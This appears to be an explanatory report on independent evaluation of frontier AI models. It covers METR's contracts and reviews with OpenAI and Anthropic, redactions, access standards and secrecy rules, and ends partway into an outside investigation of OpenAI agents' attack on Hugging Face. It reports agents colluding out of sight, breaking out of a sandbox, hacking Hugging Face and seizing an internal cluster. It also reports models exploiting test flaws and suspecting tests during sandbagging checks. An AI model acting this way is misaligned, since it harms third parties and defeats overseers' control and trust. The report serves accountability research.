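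OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. It called them illustrative, so they don't necessarily match what METR signed. One excerpt lets evaluators use their work for non-commercial research and publication if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. The excerpt also treats the outputs of any model still unreleased on the planned publication date as confidential, along with anything the evaluator created with that model. An evaluator under this clause would therefore need OpenAI's agreement to warn the public about a model before its release.

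Another excerpt exempts results from the public version of the model from confidentiality, but not results from versions that OpenAI never released. Evaluators often want to test a version without safeguards, and those results would remain confidential for two years unless OpenAI approved their publication, or longer if they counted as trade secrets. One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not have shown readers the clause that limited its report without permission.

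OpenAI had a reasonable case for reviewing the reports because it had given evaluators early models, internal test results and, in some cases, raw chains of thought. METR agreed that developers should be able to check reports for accidental disclosure of such material. But a developer can protect its secrets by removing them from a report, without having the power to block the whole report. METR's assurance that OpenAI would not block one was informal.

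### How METR reviewed a confidential report

In its risk report of summer 2025, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of sabotage. METR's job was then to read and criticise that argument, including the parts the public would not see.

On 20 August Anthropic gave a small team at METR the draft with its planned redactions and the text that would replace them. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR also received a review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic permitted METR to talk to Apollo Research about an early version of the model that Apollo had tested. Without such permission, evaluators bound by separate NDAs may be unable to discuss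 the same model with each other.

METR then sent Anthropic an **assurance checklist**, a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had first used such a checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers had made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

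The version for Anthropic contained ten assumptions. Among them were that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a dangerous ability, that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen, and that the reasoning METR could read was the raw text rather than a summary. A catch-all item covered any other information Anthropic had that researchers would consider essential for judging the limits of the model's abilities, which makes it harder for a developer to withhold an awkward fact merely because nobody thought to ask about it.

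A developer can give false answers, knowingly or not, so METR asked Anthropic to make the document available to its employees, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. METR also began interviewing employees who had not seen the answers. The public can read the questions but not Anthropic's answers. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the public can read a summary of OpenAI's answers. METR stated that it had not verified those answers and was assuming they were true.

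METR followed up in writing and in calls, asking about training methods, effective compute, the accuracy of the systems that monitored the model, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions, and whistleblowing. Anthropic supplied evidence on the monitoring systems and the persona, but METR did not publish it. On whistleblowing, Anthropic said that its policies covered the risk report and that nobody had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage. Readers can't determine from that answer whether employees had concerns that they never reported.

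Finally, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions without revealing what they contained. METR considered four things:

- **Scope:** how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of material it was.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions fairly weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency.
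- **Materiality:** whether anything removed mattered to METR's main disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. METR thought it useful to confirm this publicly, because readers could then be more confident that nothing was missing elsewhere.

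Anthropic also changed its report in response to the review before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new. This is how a review should work, but readers could not see most of the objections that Anthropic had addressed. When METR next reviewed a risk report, it published two versions of its review.

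### Five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and wrote another report on the risk of sabotage. The *Sabotage Risk Report* said the company would remove text if it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the public benefit did not justify. The second ground resembles the exception in the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Anthropic also promised to ask every reviewer, internal and external, whether the redactions were appropriate.

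METR received the draft on 11 February and sent back its criticism two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. METR published reviews of both drafts, and METR (2026) recommended that readers start with the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. The revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, and readers can compare the reviews to find each of them in full.

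Anthropic had removed five passages and given a reason for each in a footnote, labelling four of them "intellectual property protection". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted these labels overall but said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The correction is small, but "intellectual property" suggests a technical secret that belongs to the company, whereas almost any fact that might affect its business can be commercially sensitive. Readers who had not seen the passage could not tell which description fitted.

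Anthropic labelled the fifth passage "public safety reasons", but METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". Operational security usually means keeping details of an organisation's workings from potential attackers, so Anthropic was apparently protecting itself as well as the public. It may have had good reason to do both, but its label mentioned only public safety.

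METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. In 2026 it did not identify the passage or the information, so nobody outside the two organisations knew what to ask for. In 2025 it had said publicly which information it wanted Anthropic to summarise.

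Besides the redacted passages, METR saw Anthropic's private answers to its many questions, and it did not review whether each answer should have been public. It said that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions, but it marked several points where the private answers had led it to withdraw or soften a criticism.

For example, Anthropic had reported that the new model was more willing than earlier ones to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this meant little without an explanation of the cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers know that METR found the explanation convincing, but they don't know what it was.

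Elsewhere, the review made private information public. Anthropic had used an earlier Claude model to check whether any of its training tasks might reward a model for seeking power, and it reported that the check had failed to run on "a small minority" of them. METR gave the figure, 4%, and added that people at Anthropic had done a basic review of those tasks to make sure they did not seem more worrying than the others. METR also disclosed that one of the sabotage tests had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. METR was slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

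METR could also use confidential information to challenge a public claim. Anthropic argued that the good record of Opus 4.5 was reassuring about its successor, Opus 4.6, because the two models were so similar. After Anthropic privately told METR how the scale and training had changed, METR thought the differences were plausibly too large for that record to provide strong assurance. The public learned of this conclusion but did not see the figures for scale and training.

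Anthropic also had some control over METR's review. During the check before publication, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about those changes in scale and training. METR disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

Anthropic also kept a general right to veto the review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, people could have noticed that it never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block their publication.

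### One missing answer in a staff survey

METR's next review was more critical, which tested how Anthropic would react. It covered the section of a broader risk report, also dated February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models were not close to automating research and development. Because the models now scored too high on most of the relevant tests for the results to be informative, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.

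METR had already questioned this claim in March, using information Anthropic had published. Of the 16, three had at first thought such a replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had all either changed their minds or had a different threshold in mind. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

For the new review, Anthropic shared the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also reported that the lowest estimate employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who put the odds at 45% would have counted as a sceptic. METR saw no reason to think the conversations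 had involved strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of them.

An outsider could have noticed the small sample and the changed answers, but the public learned of the missing answer only because Anthropic gave METR private information and then let METR publish its findings.

METR again published two reviews. The original listed the miscount as a significant issue, and the updated one assumed that Anthropic would correct it. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the report based on that evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

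Anthropic had a veto over this review too, but requested no redactions. This shows that the company would tolerate public criticism of its reasoning. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if an evaluator concluded that a model it was selling was dangerous.

METR wrote little in its review about what Anthropic had withheld from its own report. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions this time, although the contents page of the company's February risk report lists a whole appendix as redacted. The section on automated research also relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish. METR found that the public summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally agreed with what it had received, but it did not judge whether Anthropic should have published more.

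### The Frontier Risk Report

In its reviews for Anthropic, METR had criticised an argument by the developer. For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report covered AI agents that the four companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March, and the risk that some of these agents might start running without human knowledge or permission. METR chose fixed dates because a company can use a powerful model internally for some time before releasing it, or never release it.

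Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR had separately tested Anthropic's safeguards from inside the company, at an Anthropic employee's suggestion, and also used some of those findings.

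METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report using only those facts and public information. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements. In a summary reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR said the companies could approve the evidence "but had no editorial control".

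Suppose METR had concluded from a confidential figure that one company was checking too little of its agents' work. The company could have refused to let METR publish the figure, but it could not have rewritten the conclusion, which METR could still have stated in a form that revealed nothing confidential. A conclusion is easier to dismiss without its evidence, however, so control over evidence still gives a company some influence over how persuasive the report is.

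The companies received a draft one week before publication. METR told them this was a notice, not a request for approval. It then made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

METR opened the report with a **redaction summary statement**, in which it declared that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR had made similar declarations within its reviews of Anthropic's reports, but this one was a short, standard notice at the front. If a company had removed something important and not let METR mention the redaction in the text, METR could have "qualified" the statement, much as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion on a company's accounts.

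In the statement, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR neither marked those gaps nor qualified the statement. Companies could also ask METR to anonymise information, so a reader might learn that something had happened but not at which company.

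Companies also had the right to leave the pilot silently. The four named companies all stayed to the end, but if a fifth had joined and then left, METR could not have said so. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to assessors and to the public.

The new terms did not apply to all of METR's work with OpenAI. In June 2026, a month after the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provided more than it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including a version of the model without safeguards, updated answers to the questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report, and accounts of internal incidents. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve the text, and METR repeated its warning about OpenAI's right to block conclusions.

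### What a reader can check

Readers of these reviews can check METR's reasoning wherever the evidence is public. They can count the marked redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, compare the two versions of METR's review, or look up the 16 employees' initial answers. Other researchers can also test models that are commercially available.

Private facts are harder to check, even when METR explains exactly how it used them. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It measured capability by the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. OpenAI might have used similar models internally for some time before the release, which would put its progress further ahead than the public could see. To account for this, METR assumed a head start of 60 days.

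The assumption matters because this measure grows exponentially. If capability doubles every *T* days, a head start of *d* days multiplies the forecast by

2^(*d*/*T*).

At the faster of the two growth rates METR discussed, a doubling about every four months, a 60-day head start raises the forecast by roughly 40% and a 120-day head start doubles it. METR's calculation gave an upper estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and it adopted a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information about the head start, and METR said the ceiling was justified. Readers can repeat the calculation for a head start of any length, but only OpenAI and METR know the actual length.

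In some cases METR could not check the facts either. It took OpenAI's assurances as true and could not verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. For such claims, an evaluator can still be of some use by asking precise questions and putting the answers on record with someone outside the company. Anthropic discovered the error about its training methods because METR asked for details, and a company that lies in a written answer risks exposure by its own employees. But a developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so.

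Readers also can't tell from a declared redaction whether the evaluator received everything it needed. METR can confirm that a redacted paragraph was unimportant only if it has read the paragraph, so it can't vouch for documents it was never told about. The catch-all item on the checklist and the interviews with employees addressed this problem, but they depended on what Anthropic chose to disclose and which employees volunteered. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that testing before release could not show whether models were merely getting better at escaping detection, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

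All of these checks also depended on someone commissioning a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, gained the power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The trust had not requested one when Anthropic published another risk report, with an incident redacted, in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

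## 2025 and 2026: written standards for access and for keeping secrets

Until the middle of 2025, evaluators negotiated access with each developer separately, and a term one company accepted did not bind the others. European officials, academics and groups of evaluators then began to write general rules, mostly about what evaluators should receive. METR also published its rules for keeping developers' secrets, which matter just as much to a company deciding what to share.

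### The European code and the word "appropriate"

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties, though companies may choose another. Its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, requiring access to models or recalling models.

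A developer that signs the code must have independent external evaluators test its model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions: the developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators, particularly if developers set security requirements that small non-profits struggle to meet.

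The code asks developers to give evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Charnock and colleagues describe its more detailed provisions, which say that once a model is on the market, external evaluators should be able to use the versions with the fewest safety measures and read their chains of thought. Depending on the risk and the kind of test, evaluators should also receive the training data, earlier evaluation results, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the document describing the model's intended behavior. They should test whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. ARC Evals had nothing like this access when it tested GPT-4 in 2023, without the final version or the ability to fine-tune the model.

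Most of these provisions apply only as far as is "appropriate". The code doesn't specify what that means for a particular model, but it gives three standards. "Best practice" is what model providers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risk. "The state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice, and "more innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art. A company that follows best practice, or even the state of the art, has not necessarily complied. Best practice also depends on what companies already do, so if they all gave evaluators very little, it would not require much more.

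The vagueness is understandable, because a list of required techniques would soon go out of date and a minor update doesn't need as much scrutiny as a much more capable model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, used the same word in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which outlined how its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". But the developer makes the first judgement about what is appropriate, and an evaluator who disagrees can cite little in the text. The code is most specific about time, giving a figure of at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

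### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to fill the gap with three **Access Levels**, AL1 to AL3, which they believe match the code's three standards. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The levels build on a distinction between black-box access, in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access, in which they can also examine and alter its internal workings. Grey-box access lies in between.

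| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Black-box use, with chain of thought; versions from several stages of training; a version that does not refuse; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | Full view of the model's internal activity; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets; direct tests of the filters |
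| **Information** | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; the developer's statements about its own tests; how the filters work and perform | Settings and tool connections used in the product; detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
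| **Suggested for** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The paper cites METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) for the rules on employees' access. It makes sense that METR is interested in such rules, because a safeguard on the public product does not protect against a thief or a misbehaving agent inside the company.

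AL1, the lowest level, is called "minimal", but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had only one week, a quarter of the time it requires. AL2 partly restores access that companies had offered before. In 2023, for example, OpenAI published guides to fine-tuning and log-probabilities for developers using its models. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days or disclosed more about training data than AL1 requires. No external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the case for AL3 rests on research with models whose weights anyone can download.

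The paper's main argument is that limited access causes errors in both directions. Evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, or they may overestimate one because they had no time to repeat a test. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a model gives a certain answer with probability *p*, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model gives a particular answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to give that exact answer. This works only for wordings the evaluator has thought of, but it can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed.

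Two cases in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) show what evaluators gain from looking beyond a score. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to the removal of an ability or block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. The answers alone would have been too reassuring. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks of about 13 hours. When people reviewed the model's successes, they found that it had sometimes exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

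Different forms of access also affect each other's value. An evaluator with three days can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents. A developer nervous about sharing documents could allow deeper tests of the model instead, and log-probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline. But such substitutions have limits. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, may be very hard to find from outside, even for someone who has read all the training data.

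### How the access paper deals with leaks

Charnock and colleagues listed technical, legal and physical security measures and left the parties to combine them, rather than assigning a fixed set to each level. The measures include reading rooms, remote interfaces, encrypted file transfers, logs of who opened which file, written rules for how the evaluator will work, escorts and background checks.

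According to the paper, existing measures would deal with most of the risk at AL2. One is the secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that can let an evaluator test a model without receiving a copy. Such tools still have practical problems, such as needing every party online at the same time. AL3 might have to wait until these tools work reliably, although evaluators could also do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises.

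The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" and unlikely to cause significant security risks. Elsewhere it says grey-box access brings more significant risks than black-box access. Both statements can be true if the security measures work. But the evidence that they would comes mainly from other industries, and Charnock and colleagues had no record of how often AI evaluators had leaked secrets.

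Developers also have practical objections. Their staff have to set up the security measures and supervise the evaluators, and the people with the right experience may be busy. A longer evaluation can delay a release. A model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test a different version from the one the company sells. These are good reasons to start evaluations earlier and to briefly retest the final version, but they don't justify giving evaluators only a week.

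Access alone does not make an evaluation convincing, because an evaluator with excellent access could still do careless work or lack the freedom to report the findings. In the same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale of four "assurance levels", which grades how much confidence an audit can provide.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators wrote their own standard in December 2025 through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that includes METR, SecureBio, Transluce, the research institute RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage founded. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the network's public launch in San Diego with the standard, which covers independent evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the standard's first version, AEF-1, to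 4 December.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators need enough technical access to at least ask the model whatever they like, and ideally to examine its internals. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. They also need "analytic autonomy", meaning control over the evaluation's scope and methods and over how they present the results.

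How much computing power an evaluator has can change the result. OpenAI reported that in the British institute's tests of hacking ability, a model performed up to 59% better when it could process and produce ten times as much text. Performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. An evaluator limited to the smaller amount would have made the model look less dangerous than it was.

AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users can fine-tune the model. This is a modest request, since it only gives safety evaluators access that users already have.

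The condition on presenting results is harder to reconcile with the contracts evaluators were signing. Two weeks before the date on AEF-1, OpenAI had published contract excerpts that required its written approval before an evaluator published anything. METR, a founding member of the forum, had just released its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a similar right of approval. A developer's legal right to block a report, even if never used, is difficult to reconcile with the evaluator's control over how the results are presented. METR had in effect helped write a minimum standard that its own recent work arguably did not meet, which shows how far the standard was from ordinary practice. METR had already told readers about the problem.

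According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, endorsed the standard's key provisions. METR receives a small part of its income from a contract to advise that office on how to assess loss of control. The contract gives METR a way to contribute its expertise to regulation, but it also means that the office is not a fully independent judge of a standard METR helped to write.

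Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluation can meet all the conditions without any assurance that the evaluator will be able to do another. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by an international network of government institutes, and found that groups that designed evaluations but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. When Kenya's institute took part in a joint test of AI agents in 2025, its staff created tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models.

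The study's sample is small, and METR has far more money and influence than most of the groups in it. But the study treats credits from a model provider as giving an evaluator only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. That rule of thumb also applies to METR, which relies on large amounts of free model use. Evaluators can use AEF-1 to argue for better terms, but a developer can still decline to invite them back.

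OpenAI's proposals, published in a May 2026 playbook, focus on what evaluators should report. OpenAI wants them to describe the system they tested, the budget, the methods they used to get the best performance, and their checks for cheating and deliberate failure. These requirements are useful, and many are stricter than common practice. But they are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook does not specify who decides whether a concern justifies an exception. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in September that evaluators still had no uniform set of rules.

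### METR's rules for keeping secrets

A developer that accepts these standards still has to trust the people it lets in. In February 2026 METR published an outline of how it handles confidential information. Its policy sorts information into six levels, ranging from public information to information restricted to a small group within METR. The levels cover information about models as well as METR's relationships with developers, its work on public policy and its funding. The name of each chat channel and document starts with its level, so staff don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for sharing.

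At the strictest end, METR hides even the fact that it is testing a particular company's model. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff call the developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is, because people who use the real name in private are more likely to use it by accident elsewhere.

METR also keeps some of its code secret, because changes made to suit an unreleased model could reveal something about that model. The agents it uses for testing are public, and much of its staff can read the software that analyses the results. For each evaluation, METR therefore makes a secret copy of both that only the people on that evaluation can open.

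METR checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires. New staff then have one-to-one training in which a colleague asks them the sort of awkward questions they might face at a conference or a party. The policy supplies standard answers. It also warns of less obvious ways to reveal a secret:

- A meeting title may appear on the screen outside the room.
- People in the next room may overhear a conversation.
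- A bet on a public forecasting site may reflect inside knowledge.
- Saying that METR does not have access to a model may reveal something too.

If METR staff told anyone who asked "no" whenever they didn't have a company's next model, declining to answer would reveal that they did. They can keep the secret only by declining every time, including when they have nothing to hide.

METR expects some mistakes in handling secrets, so staff report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and METR logs slips and near misses and works out what went wrong. It also makes a point of praising people who handle secrets carefully. This approach is probably wise, because a policy that only punished mistakes would encourage people to hide them.

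### How METR's security failed

The theft of a METR key in March 2026 began outside this well-protected system. According to METR, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the control panel, which AI had largely written, silently turned off the login, and the server was open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked one of the agents for the key to the models.

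The thief then used the key for three weeks. METR was used to heavy use and strange error messages during large evaluations, so neither stood out. The developer had given METR the $600,000 worth of credits for free, so METR had no bill to limit its spending, and at the time it could not set a limit for that kind of key. METR cancelled the key as soon as it traced the problem, and told the developer. It later tightened its rules on putting METR keys and data on other people's equipment.

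In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. METR shut down nearly all its public services, including a website for reading transcripts of its tests. The site had a bug that could let visitors retrieve unpublished results, and METR put the relevant part back online a few days later without noticing it. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

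The database behind the site was supposed to contain only results from ordinary public models, but it also held some sensitive outputs by mistake. The attackers had tried that part of the site in passing but apparently didn't find the bug.

These incidents give developers some reason for concern and some reassurance. In March, METR's separation of sensitive and ordinary work succeeded because the researcher had no sensitive keys to lose. In May, the separation failed because someone or something put data in the wrong place, and the six levels don't protect a file with the wrong label. METR learned about both the hackers and the bug from outsiders. It has since hired a head of security and made plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

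Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described another fear, that an evaluator's staff will take secrets to a rival company. The incidents provide little evidence about that risk, because they involved accidents and outside attackers, and nobody at METR took secrets to a rival. A developer's own employees can also cause accidents and attract attackers.

They also suggest that developers should treat models and documents differently. METR could cancel a stolen key, and the model itself never left the developer's servers, but a competitor who learns a training method cannot be made to forget it. A stolen key to a model without safeguards would still be dangerous, especially if it worked for three weeks, but spending limits and closer monitoring can shorten that period. Reading rooms are therefore most justified for documents about architecture and training.

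### What secrecy prevents evaluators from saying

Codenames and secret copies of code keep almost nothing useful from the public, but METR's limits on what its staff may say about developers keep back more. Staff may comment using only public information and must make that clear. They may make specific points, such as that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one model did better than another in METR's tests. They should avoid sweeping claims, such as that every company's AI is far from managing a particular task, unless METR is making the claim officially.

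The rule makes sense because listeners would assume that someone from METR knew about unreleased models, so even a casual remark could reveal a secret or start a rumour. A wrong remark could also be unfair to a company that could not reply without disclosing its plans.

But suppose a company's chief executive says in public that AI cannot yet carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and METR has just watched an unreleased model do it. A METR researcher who is asked about the claim can cite only public results, which may support it. The researcher would then mislead the audience while saying only true things. METR could issue an official statement, but it may need the developer's consent if its NDA covers the test.

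Secrecy can also make the evaluation worse. If only the people on a project can read a model's outputs, expert colleagues outside the project can't point out when they have misread one. METR reduces this problem by sharing its general methods more widely among its staff, and it publishes many of them later.

Giving evaluators greater access does not necessarily give the public more information. An evaluator at AL3 would know nearly everything relevant about a model, but much of it would come under an NDA, one of the measures Charnock and colleagues list for making such access safe. A report that described its access as AL3 would show that the evaluator was well informed, but not whether it had been free to publish bad news. Anyone who adopts the levels should therefore also state the publication terms.

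Control over evaluators' notes raises a similar problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that agreements could regulate how evaluators store, delete and review their notes, or place the notes with a neutral third party. It also warns that too much control by the developer could undermine an assessment's independence. Evaluators who have to hand over all their notes on leaving may be unable to defend a disputed finding later. Leaving the notes with a third party seems the better compromise, because the developer could keep copies from circulating but could not destroy the evidence.

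The hardest case is an urgent danger that an evaluator cannot describe without breaking a contract. METR's public outline mentions no exception for emergencies, although the full policy includes guidance on difficult cases. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but an evaluator would need to know whether a disclosure is protected before making it. In September 2026, evaluators called for better terms in a public letter, and control over publication became a central issue in the negotiations that followed.

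Developers can influence even what METR publishes about itself. Before METR released its account of the stolen key and the exposed database, it showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after hearing from them.

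## July and August 2026: the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. These models had weaker safeguards than the ones OpenAI releases to the public. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, which lasted until 13 July. OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident".

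OpenAI was slow to recognise its part in the attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved. That day, some of those agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

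OpenAI then let three outsiders examine part of what had happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* described OpenAI's decision as voluntary. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a 91-page report that covers the terms of their access as well as the attack.

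### Seven questions about eighteen days

The agreement, which the two sides reached on 29 July, limited the investigation to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their main actions, in order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
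6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It was worth asking, though it might seem to shift attention from the developer to the people who wrote the test. They estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be hacked in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

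The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software service that day, and the second because it was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own account and the agents' records supported the second date. Checking the first was outside the investigators' remit. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, and Greenblatt (2026), in a post announcing the report, described 7–13 July as the period OpenAI had defined. Journalists who wrote of a one-week investigation were therefore right about the evidence, though the agreed period was longer.

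The exclusions prevented the investigators from examining whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster happened after the period under investigation.

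Some of these exclusions kept OpenAI's own conduct out of the investigation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that in late May an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected service, and the hacking tests resumed. An outside investigator could usefully have asked why the warning did not reach them, but the investigation's scope excluded both May and questions about safeguards.

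The investigators also could not investigate a possible cause of the unauthorised communication between agents. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took instructions from each other. OpenAI looked into this and concluded that the communication probably did start with that training. It also reported that such communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. These findings may well be right, but no outsider tested them.

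### From two days to six

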